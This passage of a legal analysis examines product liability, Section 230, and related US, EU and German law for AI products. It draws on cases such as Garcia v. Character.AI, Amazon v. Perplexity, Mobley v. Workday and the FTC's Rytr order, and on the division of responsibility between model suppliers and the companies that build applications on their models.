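Judge Anne Conway made the same distinction in Garcia. Some of the complaint was about content, such as the characters' sexual messages and remarks about suicide. Other parts alleged design defects: the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent material, and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. She held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in its design.

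Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, connect this ruling with the litigation over teenagers' use of social media, in which plaintiffs attack features such as endless scrolling and push notifications. In their view, courts care less about whether software in general is a product than about whether a particular feature works like something product liability already covers. A defendant may therefore have to hand over its internal tests and design documents even if it eventually wins.

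Garcia's lawyers read the ruling more broadly. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) announced that the language model itself was a product, but the order's conclusion covers only the app. The difference matters when one company makes the app and another makes the model, because a court could treat the contract assistant as a product and still have to decide whether the rented model inside it is a component or a service.

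#### Why the claim against Google survived

Google argued that the complaint identified no Google part inside Character.AI and no substantial role in integrating one. The judge agreed in part, reasoning that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. She compared this to an earlier case in which generic drug makers copied a brand-name company's label, which did not make that company the supplier of a component.

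But Garcia also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development, and that Character Technologies built the app on Google's architecture. To show that Google participated, she cited the cloud partnership and alleged that the app "wouldn't be a product" without Google's chips. Finally, she alleged that integrating the model made the app defective, because the model's human-like manner led Sewell to read too much into its messages. Together, these allegations were enough for the component claim to continue.

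The reasoning about participation is the weakest part of the ruling. Supplying chips, even indispensable ones, is not obviously the same as helping to decide how a model fits into an app, and the Restatement's commentary excludes standalone technical services. The judge herself cited a case in which designing car seats with the carmaker Saturn did not amount to substantial participation. If supplying computing power were enough, almost every cloud company would share responsibility for its customers' AI products. The ruling is easier to defend if the cloud partnership is considered together with the claim that Google built the original model.

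Google also had to face a claim that it had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help beyond routine business services. To show knowledge, Garcia relied on internal Google research about the dangers of its models. The judge contrasted the case with *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 Supreme Court case in which platforms had given the terrorist group ISIS only the services they gave everyone. Google's services were available only to sophisticated customers, and Google had allegedly tailored them to Character Technologies.

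#### How much the ruling decided

The judge was deciding a motion to dismiss, which tests whether a claim would succeed if the alleged facts were true, so she did not find that Google had supplied a component or that the app had caused the death. She also declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Google denied any role in making or running the app or its components, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025). Other courts may follow the order but do not have to, because it is a trial court's ruling.

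### What an ordinary API supplier could argue

A company that sells the same API to everyone can distinguish itself from Google in Garcia in several ways. It did not employ the application company's founders, own a note convertible into that company's shares or tailor computers to its needs. It usually hasn't seen the product's design, and it has no actual knowledge of a defect unless somebody reports one. These arguments are strong for versions 2 to 4 of the contract assistant, in which the seller writes the harness and only calls an outside model.

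Google was protected to the extent that it had only published technology that others could imitate. That point would help an API supplier less, because the supplier runs the model that generates the answers and can hardly deny supplying something. A developer that publishes open weights falls in between. It doesn't run the model, but it supplies the working component, not just a description of how to build one.

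Sayidali, in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, concludes that suppliers who customise their models or help integrate them may face component claims. She suggests that they build safety features into the model, or require customers to use content filters and pass safety tests. But the more closely a supplier inspects and corrects a customer's product, the easier it becomes to argue that the supplier participated in its design. A condition that applies to all customers is probably safer for the supplier than a detailed review of one customer's harness, although the review might prevent more harm.

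A supplier could also argue that its model is not a product. OpenAI made this argument about ChatGPT when it asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. It also argued that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime. In a motion against one plaintiff, who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack, OpenAI said it could not have known what the gunman was planning (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

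OpenAI is both the model developer and the application company in those suits, so they don't address whether a supplier is liable for a product its customer built. The rulings could still affect such suppliers. If a court held that a complete chatbot is not a product, it would be hard to treat the model behind it as a product component. If the court followed Garcia, the result would depend on whether the plaintiffs objected to ChatGPT's design or to the information it gave. Defendants may have other protection, such as Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for other people's content.

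### The new EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes much of this argument unnecessary by including software in its definition of a product. It covers products first placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Until a correction in May 2026, the text read "after 9 December". Because the old directive covered products from before that date, a product launched on 9 December itself would have fallen under neither.

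A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the seller presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it, and whether it can keep learning after its release. The injured person does not need to show that anyone was careless.

#### Which companies are liable

The manufacturer of a finished product is liable for the whole product, including any defective component that it integrated or allowed someone else to integrate. The directive defines a manufacturer as a company that develops a product, has one designed, or presents itself as the maker by putting its name on one. A company that only puts its own logo on a chatbot is therefore a manufacturer for liability purposes, though it is probably not the chatbot's provider under the AI Act.

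The manufacturer of a defective component is also liable if the component made the finished product defective. Components can be intangible, and they include a "related service", a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. A hosted language model fits this description well, because a contract assistant cannot review anything without its model. When one company develops the model and another hosts it, the directive does not clearly identify which is the component's manufacturer, so an injured person could reasonably sue both.

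In the EU, the supplier of a defective component can be liable even if it took no part in integrating it into the finished product. It can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the finished product's design or from instructions the product's manufacturer gave it. Under the second American route, the plaintiff has to prove that the supplier participated in the integration.

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market becomes a manufacturer too. Product safety law determines which changes are substantial. If that law sets no threshold, a change is substantial when it creates or increases a hazard and alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee.

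This test has no minimum amount of training. Suppose a company removes a model's safeguards with a few hours of fine-tuning and publishes the result commercially. The fine-tuning would be far below the AI Act's one-third threshold, but the company would probably be a manufacturer under the directive. It could avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part it did not affect. That defence suits a car with new brakes better than a neural network, because even LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place, can change the model's answers on any subject.

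The modification rule makes little difference to the seller of version 5, the lightly fine-tuned contract assistant, because the seller is already the manufacturer of the finished assistant. Using a free model does not reduce the seller's responsibility either. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which protects a hobbyist who publishes a model but not a company that builds that model into a commercial product.

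#### Evidence, joint liability and recourse

An injured person usually cannot tell why a language model gave a particular answer. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the defendant refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what is presumed is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

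When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can collect full compensation from one of them, which can then seek a contribution from the others under national law. None of them can use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person. The liability cap in a host's API terms therefore has no effect on that person, although it may limit how much the application company can recover from the host.

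The directive makes one exception, which covers small software companies but not large model developers. If a small company supplies a component, such as a search tool for the contract assistant, and the assistant's seller agreed to waive its right of recourse, the seller cannot recover from that company.

#### National laws

The directive does not apply directly, so each member state has to write it into national law by 9 December 2026. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished doing so. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

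The Bundestag later passed Germany's new product liability law in the week of 8 October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) reported in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* on 1 December that the new rules would cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December.

States generally may not make their rules stricter or looser than the directive, but it leaves them some choices. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) found that most published bills kept the development risk defence, which protects a company if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Finland's draft omits it. The defence could matter a great deal for language models, because their developers often cannot predict particular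 failures. The German and Slovak drafts omit the special rule on recourse against small software companies, which the German government considered unnecessary because companies can already waive recourse by contract.

The EU could still adopt separate rules on AI liability. Members of the European Parliament were divided in October over whether to revive them, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

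### A missed clause that costs a business money

Suppose a manufacturer uses version 3 of the contract assistant, the one with document retrieval. The assistant fails to flag a clause that makes the manufacturer pay for all delays, and the clause later costs it €500,000.

The manufacturer has no claim under the EU directive because it is a company, and only natural persons can claim compensation. The directive is also limited to death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, so it doesn't cover money lost on a bad bargain. Even a self-employed consultant who signed the same contract in her own name would therefore have no claim.

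Section 5 of the American Restatement also covers only harm to people or property. The manufacturer would have trouble recovering a purely financial loss under that section, so it may have to rely on its contract with the seller or on another claim, such as negligence or misrepresentation.

If the contract limits the seller's liability to a year's fees, as OpenAI's terms do for most claims, a customer that paid €6,000 might recover only €6,000 of its €500,000 loss. The cause of the mistake hardly matters to this customer, because its contract is with the seller and not the model's supplier, but it matters to the seller, which may have a claim against its host.

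Product liability matters more if the assistant can act. If version 4, the agent, wrongly deletes a company's contract archive, the directive does not cover the loss, because it excludes data used for professional purposes. A consumer may have a claim if the agent deletes her family photographs from the cloud account where she keeps her lease.

### A missed clause that leads to an injury

To see how the two systems divide responsibility, suppose a homeowner uses a consumer edition of version 3 to check an 80-page contract for a new wood stove. The contract requires her to have the chimney inspected before she lights the stove, but the assistant leaves this out of its list of her obligations. She lights the stove without an inspection, and a fire injures her and damages her house, at a total cost of €300,000.

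The assistant could have failed in three ways. Its harness may have sent the clause to the model, but the model left it out of the answer. The inspection duty may have been in an appendix that the retrieval software never sent. Or the model may have received a clause requiring "the checks in Appendix C" without the appendix, and not warned her that something was missing. Better retrieval or a warning from the model could have prevented this third failure.

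The table assumes that the homeowner can show that the assistant was defective and caused the fire.

| Cause of the mistake | Who is liable in the United States? | Who is liable in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The seller, and the supplier if the model was itself defective or the supplier substantially helped integrate it | The seller, and the supplier if the model was defective |
| Retrieval | The seller, and the supplier only if it substantially helped integrate the model | The seller |
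| Both | The seller, and the supplier on the same conditions as for a model error | Both, if the model's failure to warn was a defect |

That is a large assumption, especially in the United States. The seller would argue that the homeowner is complaining about wrong information, which courts generally do not treat as a product. Her best reply is that the app was defectively designed. This is easier to argue if the retrieval software dropped an appendix, which is a fault in how the app works, than if the model read the clause and left it out, which looks more like bad content. The distinction from Garcia could therefore help her most when the seller's own software is at fault.

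The EU directive's broader definition of a product helps her, but the seller could still object that nobody is entitled to expect perfect contract review from a language model. That defence would be weaker if the seller's advertising had promised to find "every obligation" than if it had told customers to read the safety requirements themselves. A court could also reduce her compensation if she was at fault for not reading the contract, but not merely because the stove's installer had also been careless.

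The seller can often find the cause by comparing three records: the original contract, the prompt its harness sent, and the model's answer. If the clause is in the contract but not in the prompt, retrieval failed. If it is in the prompt but not in the answer, the model left it out. If it is in the answer but not on the homeowner's screen, the harness removed it. The seller needs to keep these records itself, because the host may not store them. Without them, the seller might have to pay the homeowner in full and then be unable to prove that the model caused the error.

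Even with the records, the supplier has a good defence to the first failure. It could argue that the seller chose a small, cheap model and gave it 80 pages at once, against the supplier's published advice. In the EU, the supplier would have to prove that this design caused the defect. In the United States, the homeowner would have to prove that the model was defective or that the supplier had helped design the product.

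If both companies are liable in the EU, the homeowner can collect the whole €300,000 from either. Suppose she collects it from the seller, and a national court assigns half of the responsibility to the model's supplier. The seller could then seek €150,000 from the supplier, but a liability cap in the API contract might limit it to €40,000. If she collected from the supplier instead, the supplier might be able to recover the full €150,000 from the seller, as long as the contract did not cap the seller's liability.

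### When the application company cannot pay

Application companies are often much smaller than the developers and hosts whose models they use. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. People with claims against a bankrupt company may recover little, even with a strong case, so they have more reason to sue a supplier that can pay. Garcia had included Google as a defendant two years before the bankruptcy announcement.

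The EU's joint liability makes such claims especially attractive. If the seller of the contract assistant were insolvent, the supplier could have to pay the homeowner's entire €300,000 and would recover very little from the seller. But the homeowner would still need to show that the model was defective. If retrieval alone was at fault, the directive would give her no claim against the supplier. Member states may, but need not, set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies. In the United States, the supplier's share would also depend on the state, since many states limit how much one defendant must pay for another's fault.

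American courts have been wary of using suppliers in this way. A 1980 decision that Drowota quoted refused to give injured people "an additional pocket" if that meant making every parts maker hire experts to check its customers' plans. This argument is weaker for a large model developer that already monitors its API for misuse and can cut off a dangerous product, but it remains fairly strong for a small host that runs open-weight models for many customers and knows little about what they build.

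## Whose words and acts an AI product's output is

An AI product can harm people who never use it. It might falsely accuse a company of fraud, or shop on a website whose owner has banned AI agents. Before a court can hold anyone liable, it has to decide whether the statement or act was the user's, the application company's or the model supplier's.

Suppose a customer asks the contract assistant about a small haulage firm, the other party to a draft agreement. The assistant falsely answers that the firm has been convicted of fraud. The customer pulls out of the deal, and the firm sues the company that sells the assistant.

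### Section 230 and content from someone else

In the United States, the seller could try to rely on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from claims over other people's content. Its main clause, quoted in Reason, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". If someone posts a false accusation on Facebook, the victim can sue the person who wrote it but not Meta.

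The protection does not cover content that the service helped make. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information, so a single statement can have several providers. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, includes a ruling on LiveRamp, a company that sold files on individuals. The court refused to protect LiveRamp because it was at least partly responsible for creating the files.

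The seller of the contract assistant would compare itself to Facebook. It runs an online service, and the accusation came from a model that another company developed and hosts. The seller would argue that the developer or host is the other content provider, and that it only displayed what it received. OpenAI could not make this argument about ChatGPT, because it has no outside model supplier.

The haulage firm would reply that the seller helped create the answer. The seller wrote the hidden instructions, used its software to choose which documents the model read, and presented the result as a finding about the firm. Any of these acts could make the seller responsible "in part", even if the model's supplier was responsible too.

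The supplier would probably deny that it provided the accusation, because it generated the text on request from a prompt that the seller's harness assembled. If each company could avoid liability by blaming the other, the firm would have nobody to sue. That gives a court a good reason to treat at least one of the companies as an author.

Either company might also argue that a model only rearranges text that other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* answers with law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also build sentences from words they have come across before, and they are still liable for defamation.

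### Early rulings on AI-generated content

The closest rulings concern advertising. In Bouck v. Meta, investors lost money on a Chinese penny stock after seeing scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates additional text and images to go with an advertiser's message. In March 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, refused to dismiss their claims on Section 230 grounds. He wrote that the tool would not have produced the language without the scammers, but that the language was "still the creation of Meta".

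On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a similar case, Suddeth v. Meta, because those plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread adverts the scammers had made. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), also on Eric Goldman's blog, covers both rulings and Seeborg's dismissal of Bouck in June. He reasoned that if Meta had helped to write the false statements, the case was really about securities fraud, and federal law bars bringing such suits under state law. So no court decided whether Meta had written anything false.

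In 2024, the same federal court had held in Ryan v. X Corp. that a website keeps its protection when it uses generative AI to moderate users' posts. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* contrasts that ruling with the advertising cases. The AI in Ryan removed or restricted other people's content, while the AI in Bouck allegedly added to it.

None of these rulings depended on who had developed the model. Meta both offered the advertising tool and, allegedly, generated the words, so Seeborg had no reason to treat those roles separately. When the model is rented, the seller offers the tool and the host generates the words, so his reasoning could support a claim against either company or both.

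Utah's June 2025 lawsuit against Snap involves an outside supplier, OpenAI. Snapchat includes a chatbot called My AI, and the Utah Department of Commerce alleges that Snap did not clearly disclose OpenAI's role in processing users' data. The state also alleges that My AI collects users' locations even in "Ghost Mode", and that Snap shared My AI conversations with OpenAI and Microsoft Advertising, according to News From The States. Snap (2025) had already sued the state in federal court, arguing that Section 230 blocks claims about features such as private and disappearing messages. But the My AI allegations concern what Snap collected and disclosed, so a court could decide them without asking who wrote the chatbot's answers.

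Lawyers disagree about how far Section 230's protection will extend. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that courts would keep extending it as far as possible, and that some had already protected companies whose algorithms were "content neutral". Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to deny this protection to AI-generated content, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. By contrast, GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* quotes Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch as saying at a hearing that AI-generated content "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content". His remark isn't binding, but the Bouck ruling supports the same view. By July 2026, two lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson saw courts becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least at the start of a case.

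### How added work weakens the defence

The table shows how the "in whole or in part" test applies to the false accusation. In versions 1 to 4, an outside host runs the model.

| Version | What the seller may have added to the accusation | Section 230 defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Relay | Nothing | Strongest, though untested |
| 2. Thin chat window | Its name, and perhaps an instruction about tone | Arguable |
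| 3. Document assistant | An instruction to look for risks, and a news story about a different firm | Weak if either contributed to the error |
| 4. Agent | The same, and a decision to email the accusation to others | Weak |
| 5 and 6. Retrained models | Further training, and the computers that generated the text | Weakest |

In version 3, the statement may be false because of the seller's work. If the seller's search software confused the haulage firm with a similarly named company, the model may have summarised the retrieved article correctly. In that case, the seller could hardly say that the model's supplier had provided the accusation.

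Versions 5 and 6 have a separate problem, because the seller runs the model. The developer published the weights months earlier and took no part in producing this answer. A company that ran a downloaded open-weight model without retraining it would have much the same problem.

More retrieval can also help the seller. Eric Goldman's blog interprets Bouck as distinguishing new text from text that a model copies word for word from its sources or its user. If the assistant quoted a newspaper's false report about the firm and named the newspaper, the seller could argue that the newspaper provided the information. A seller whose thin chat window made up the same accusation would have no such source to point to.

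### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

A German court has ruled on Google's AI Overviews, which combine retrieval with a model to summarise search results in a few paragraphs, with links to the sources. On 20 January 2026, a search for a Munich publisher's name and the German word for a scam produced an overview that began with "Yes" and included the claim that the publisher "is known for dubious business practices". Google's autocomplete suggested that search to people who typed the publisher's name.

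The overview had confused the publisher with other companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher. The publisher and a subsidiary complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that email address and directed them to an online form. Eight days later, the same kind of search still produced similar text.

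On 28 May, Munich Regional Court I ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court's *Final Judgment* (2026) records Google's defence that it ran a search engine and only displayed other people's information automatically. German courts had generally held search engines liable only after someone notified them of an obvious violation. The EU's Digital Services Act also limits the liability of companies that store or pass on other people's content.

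The court held that the overviews were Google's own content, so neither protection applied. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports the court's reasoning that the overviews answered the question in new wording, under headings that none of the sources used. More importantly, they made claims that appeared in none of the sources, so the publishers could not sue the linked websites over them. If Google only had to remove obvious violations, the publishers would often have no remedy.

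Google argued that informed users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that casual readers may take a self-contained answer at face value, and that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if users had to check every link. It also said that Google could compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone.

The court rejected some of the publishers' requests, including one to prohibit the statement that they sold subscriptions unethically, because neither overview contained it. Earlier, in September 2025, a Frankfurt court had accepted that a false overview could be unlawful but dismissed the claim before it because the summary was not false.

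The Munich decision is a preliminary injunction from a regional court. Google said in June that it would appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

Google uses its own model, and the court stressed that Google alone controls the algorithms. A seller that rents a model could argue that it controls only part of the system, and that the haulage firm still has a remedy against the model's supplier. But the seller of the document assistant can compare each answer with the documents its software retrieved, as Google could. The court also described Google as a provider under the EU AI Act, a definition that very likely covers this seller too. The thin chat window is a harder case, because its seller has no retrieved sources to check answers against.

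### Who enters a website when an agent does

The same problem arises with the acts of AI agents. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, whose optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon for the user. Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity not to let its AI products use the store. Perplexity then declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking.

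A trial court issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted it on 4 August.

The ruling depends on how the Assistant works. When a user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page. The browser on the user's computer then contacts Amazon. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly.

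The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The court held that the Assistant cannot be that "whoever" because it is "a tool, not a person". Perplexity did not access Amazon's servers either, since it only received screenshots and sent instructions (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The user was therefore the one who accessed them. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason.

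Even if the Assistant is called a tool, the court still had to decide whether Perplexity or the user was using it to enter Amazon's site, because the statute's definition of "whoever" includes companies. The court decided this mainly by looking at which computer contacted Amazon. That is easy to check, but the result might be different if a company offered an almost identical service with the browser running on its own servers.

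A better reason for the court to be cautious was that the CFAA is also a criminal law, and Amazon's reading of it could have exposed ordinary users to prosecution for shopping with an agent. Courts generally resolve doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favour.

Earlier cases did not settle the matter. In Facebook v. Power Ventures, the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook, but the court assumed that the company accessed Facebook's computers. In Meta v. BrandTotal, a trial court found no access by a browser extension that passively collected data already on the user's computer. The Assistant was more active than that extension, but it also did not connect its maker's servers to the website.

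The judges limited their holding to "access" under the CFAA on the facts before them. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes them as saying they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, such as tort law. They also said Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service.

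That last point could leave users worse off. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the shoppers themselves. He also expects courts to look more closely at how much an agent's maker does for its users, and to treat the maker as the actor once its role passes a threshold that is still undefined.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case continues in the trial court.

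Suppose version 4 of the contract assistant logs in to a trading partner's website to upload a signed agreement, although the site's terms prohibit AI agents. The seller can rely on the Perplexity ruling if the agent works through the customer's browser, but has a much weaker case if the agent logs in from the seller's servers. The model's host has a good case either way, because it only receives text and returns instructions, as Perplexity's servers did.

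### A software vendor as the employer's agent

A court has allowed an employment discrimination claim against a software vendor to proceed even though the vendor's customers made the hiring decisions. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software screens job applicants for many employers, alleging that its AI discriminated by race, age and disability. US discrimination law applies mainly to employers, so Mobley had to show that it also covered a company that only supplied their software.

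The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported Mobley. It argued that Workday functioned as an employment agency because its software rejected some applicants and advanced others (Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026). The court rejected that argument because nothing showed that Workday recruited candidates. But it accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, since they had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026).

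"Agent" has its older legal meaning here, a person or company that acts for another. Workday's software is as much a tool as Perplexity's Assistant, but the results differ because liability under the CFAA depends on who entered a computer, while the discrimination laws also cover a company that does part of an employer's hiring on its behalf.

The court let the claims proceed in July 2024. In May 2025 it conditionally certified the age claims, so Mobley can pursue them on behalf of other applicants too. Workday had objected that the effect of its tools could vary between employers. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the court rejected this because Mobley had alleged a single policy, the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. The case was still pending in April 2026, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging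 Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* (2026), and Workday has not lost on the merits.

The delegation test depends on what the product does. A company that sells a finished tool for ranking applicants has taken over part of the employer's job, even if the tool is only a short prompt sent to a model that another company hosts. The host has a good argument that no employer delegated anything to it. If an employer writes its own ranking prompt for a general assistant, the assistant's seller can make the same argument, because the employer still decides how to choose among applicants.

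### The review-writing tool Rytr

A company can also face a claim for giving customers the means to deceive others. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made this claim in 2024 against Rytr, which sold an AI writing service. The FTC did not name the model's developer, but The Tech Reviewer's *Rytr Review* describes the service as running on OpenAI's GPT-3.

Rytr offered templates for 43 kinds of text, including emails, adverts, and "Testimonial & Review". In its *Complaint*, the FTC gave the example of a user who entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo". The service returned a review written as if by a delighted dog owner, whose pet now smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. The user had supplied none of these details, so the review would almost certainly be false if anyone posted it.

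The service also let subscribers generate unlimited reviews for $29 a month. The FTC found that 24 subscribers had generated more than 10,000 reviews each. One produced more than 39,200 in a month for "replica" designer handbags and watches. The FTC concluded that the feature had little or no legitimate use and that fake reviews hurt shoppers and honest competitors. Consumer Reports agreed, arguing that dishonest businesses could easily use the tool to produce fake reviews in bulk.

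Rytr settled with the FTC and accepted an order that banned it from offering any service for generating reviews. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. Ferguson wrote that the FTC's theory would let it ban Microsoft Word because someone might use it to write a fake review (Fox Rothschild, *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus*, 2026).

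Ferguson later became FTC chairman, and on 22 December 2025 the agency set the order aside. This was the first time the FTC had acted on a White House plan requiring it to review past orders for burdens on AI innovation, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC listed three situations in which a company can be liable for supplying the means of deception:

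- it gives sellers deceptive marketing material
- its product is inherently deceptive
- it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law

The FTC found that Rytr fit none of them. The 2024 complaint had not alleged that anyone published a false review or that Rytr knew of one. Customers could also use the feature honestly, by editing the generated text into a true review.

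The lack of evidence that the reviews were published weakened the original case. But the comparison with Word understates what Rytr's service did, because the service made up details, such as a dog's shiny coat, and Word does not. It is also hard to think of an honest reason to generate 39,200 reviews of replica goods in a month. The FTC might have had a stronger case if it had traced some of those reviews to a shopping site and shown that Rytr had reason to know about them.

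Rytr's narrow template also made it an easier target than its model's developer. A general chatbot could write the same shampoo review, but nobody could plausibly claim that the whole chatbot had almost no legitimate use. A developer or host could still fall under the third situation in the FTC's list. If a host learns that an application company's customers are posting fake reviews and keeps serving the product, it may have the knowledge that the FTC found missing in Rytr's case.

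## When a model supplier counts as a third party to a conversation

AI products also process speech, including that of people who never chose to use them. Suppose the seller of the contract assistant adds a feature that listens to negotiation calls and suggests replies. The customer has agreed to this, but the haulage firm's manager on the other end may not know that software is listening.

In California, the manager's claim would depend on whether the seller is the customer's tool or an outside listener. The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), a 1967 wiretapping law, requires an outsider to get everyone's consent before listening to a conversation. People can sue for $5,000 per violation without showing a loss, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026). If a court counted each call as one violation, 10,000 calls would cost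 $50 million.

### Two tests for a vendor's software

Section 631 of CIPA has separate clauses against tapping a telephone line, reading a message in transit without everyone's consent, and using information obtained in either way. A fourth clause covers anyone who helps, which can include the business that hired the vendor. Participants in the conversation are exempt.

Two older cases mark the limits of that exemption. In Rogers v. Ulrich (1975), a man recorded his own phone call and later played the tape to others. He did not violate section 631, because a speaker always knows that the other party is listening. In Ribas v. Clark (1985), a woman had someone secretly listen to her call with her ex-husband. The California Supreme Court held that this could violate section 631, because the listener was an "unannounced second auditor".

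A vendor's software resembles both the tape recorder and the secret listener, and courts disagree over how to classify it. Under the actual-use test, which lawyers call the extension test, a vendor is a third party only if it uses the data for its own purposes. In the standard example, Graham v. Noom (2021), the software company FullStory recorded visitors' keystrokes and mouse clicks on Noom's website so that Noom could replay them. Nobody alleged that FullStory used the recordings itself, so the court treated its software as Noom's tape recorder.

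Under the capability test, a vendor counts as a third party if it could use the data for its own purposes. The court in Javier v. Assurance IQ (2023) chose this test for similar software because section 631 already has a clause on use. That clause would add almost nothing if a vendor became a third party only by using the data. The court also noted that the decision in Ribas did not depend on what the secret listener intended to do with the information.

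Before suing, a caller can rarely find out what a vendor does with a recording, so the actual-use test may lead courts to dismiss valid claims early. The capability test can cover vendors that have only followed their client's instructions, because almost any company that stores data could find some use for it.

### Google's contact-centre software

Google sells software that answers other companies' customer-service calls with a virtual agent. The software can also transcribe a call and suggest replies to a human agent. Misael Ambriz, who had called Verizon, sued Google for wiretapping.

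His first complaint failed because CIPA exempts telephone companies and their agents. Judge Rita Lin found that Google acted as Verizon's agent, according to ClassAction.org's *Google's Cloud Contact Center AI Records Customer Service Calls Without Consent*. The amended complaint also covered calls to other businesses, including a home improvement chain.

Google compared its software to a tape recorder and said it could not train its models on the calls without permission from its business customers. In February 2025 the judge adopted the capability test and let the case proceed. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) explains that Google's terms allowed it to use call data for its own purposes if the business agreed. This made it plausible that Google was capable of such use, even though the callers had no part in giving permission.

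Google also argued that its software did the listening and that software is not a "person" under the law. The judge replied that Google is a person and acted through its technology. In the Perplexity case, by contrast, the Ninth Circuit treated the AI as a tool and the user as the one who entered Amazon's site. The Ambriz ruling decided only whether the complaint was plausible, so Google can still dispute the facts.

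### A pizza order by phone

Eliza Taylor phoned a Domino's in Delano, California. According to her complaint, an automated voice thanked her for calling Domino's, then took her order, address and card details. The voice came from software supplied by ConverseNow, which handles calls for more than a thousand restaurants. ConverseNow's live agents sometimes listened in to finish complex orders and help the system learn.

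In August 2025, Judge Susan Illston of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Taylor's case proceed (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). She adopted the capability test, but the complaint alleged more than that test required. ConverseNow had stated on its website and in its privacy policy that it used calls to improve its products.

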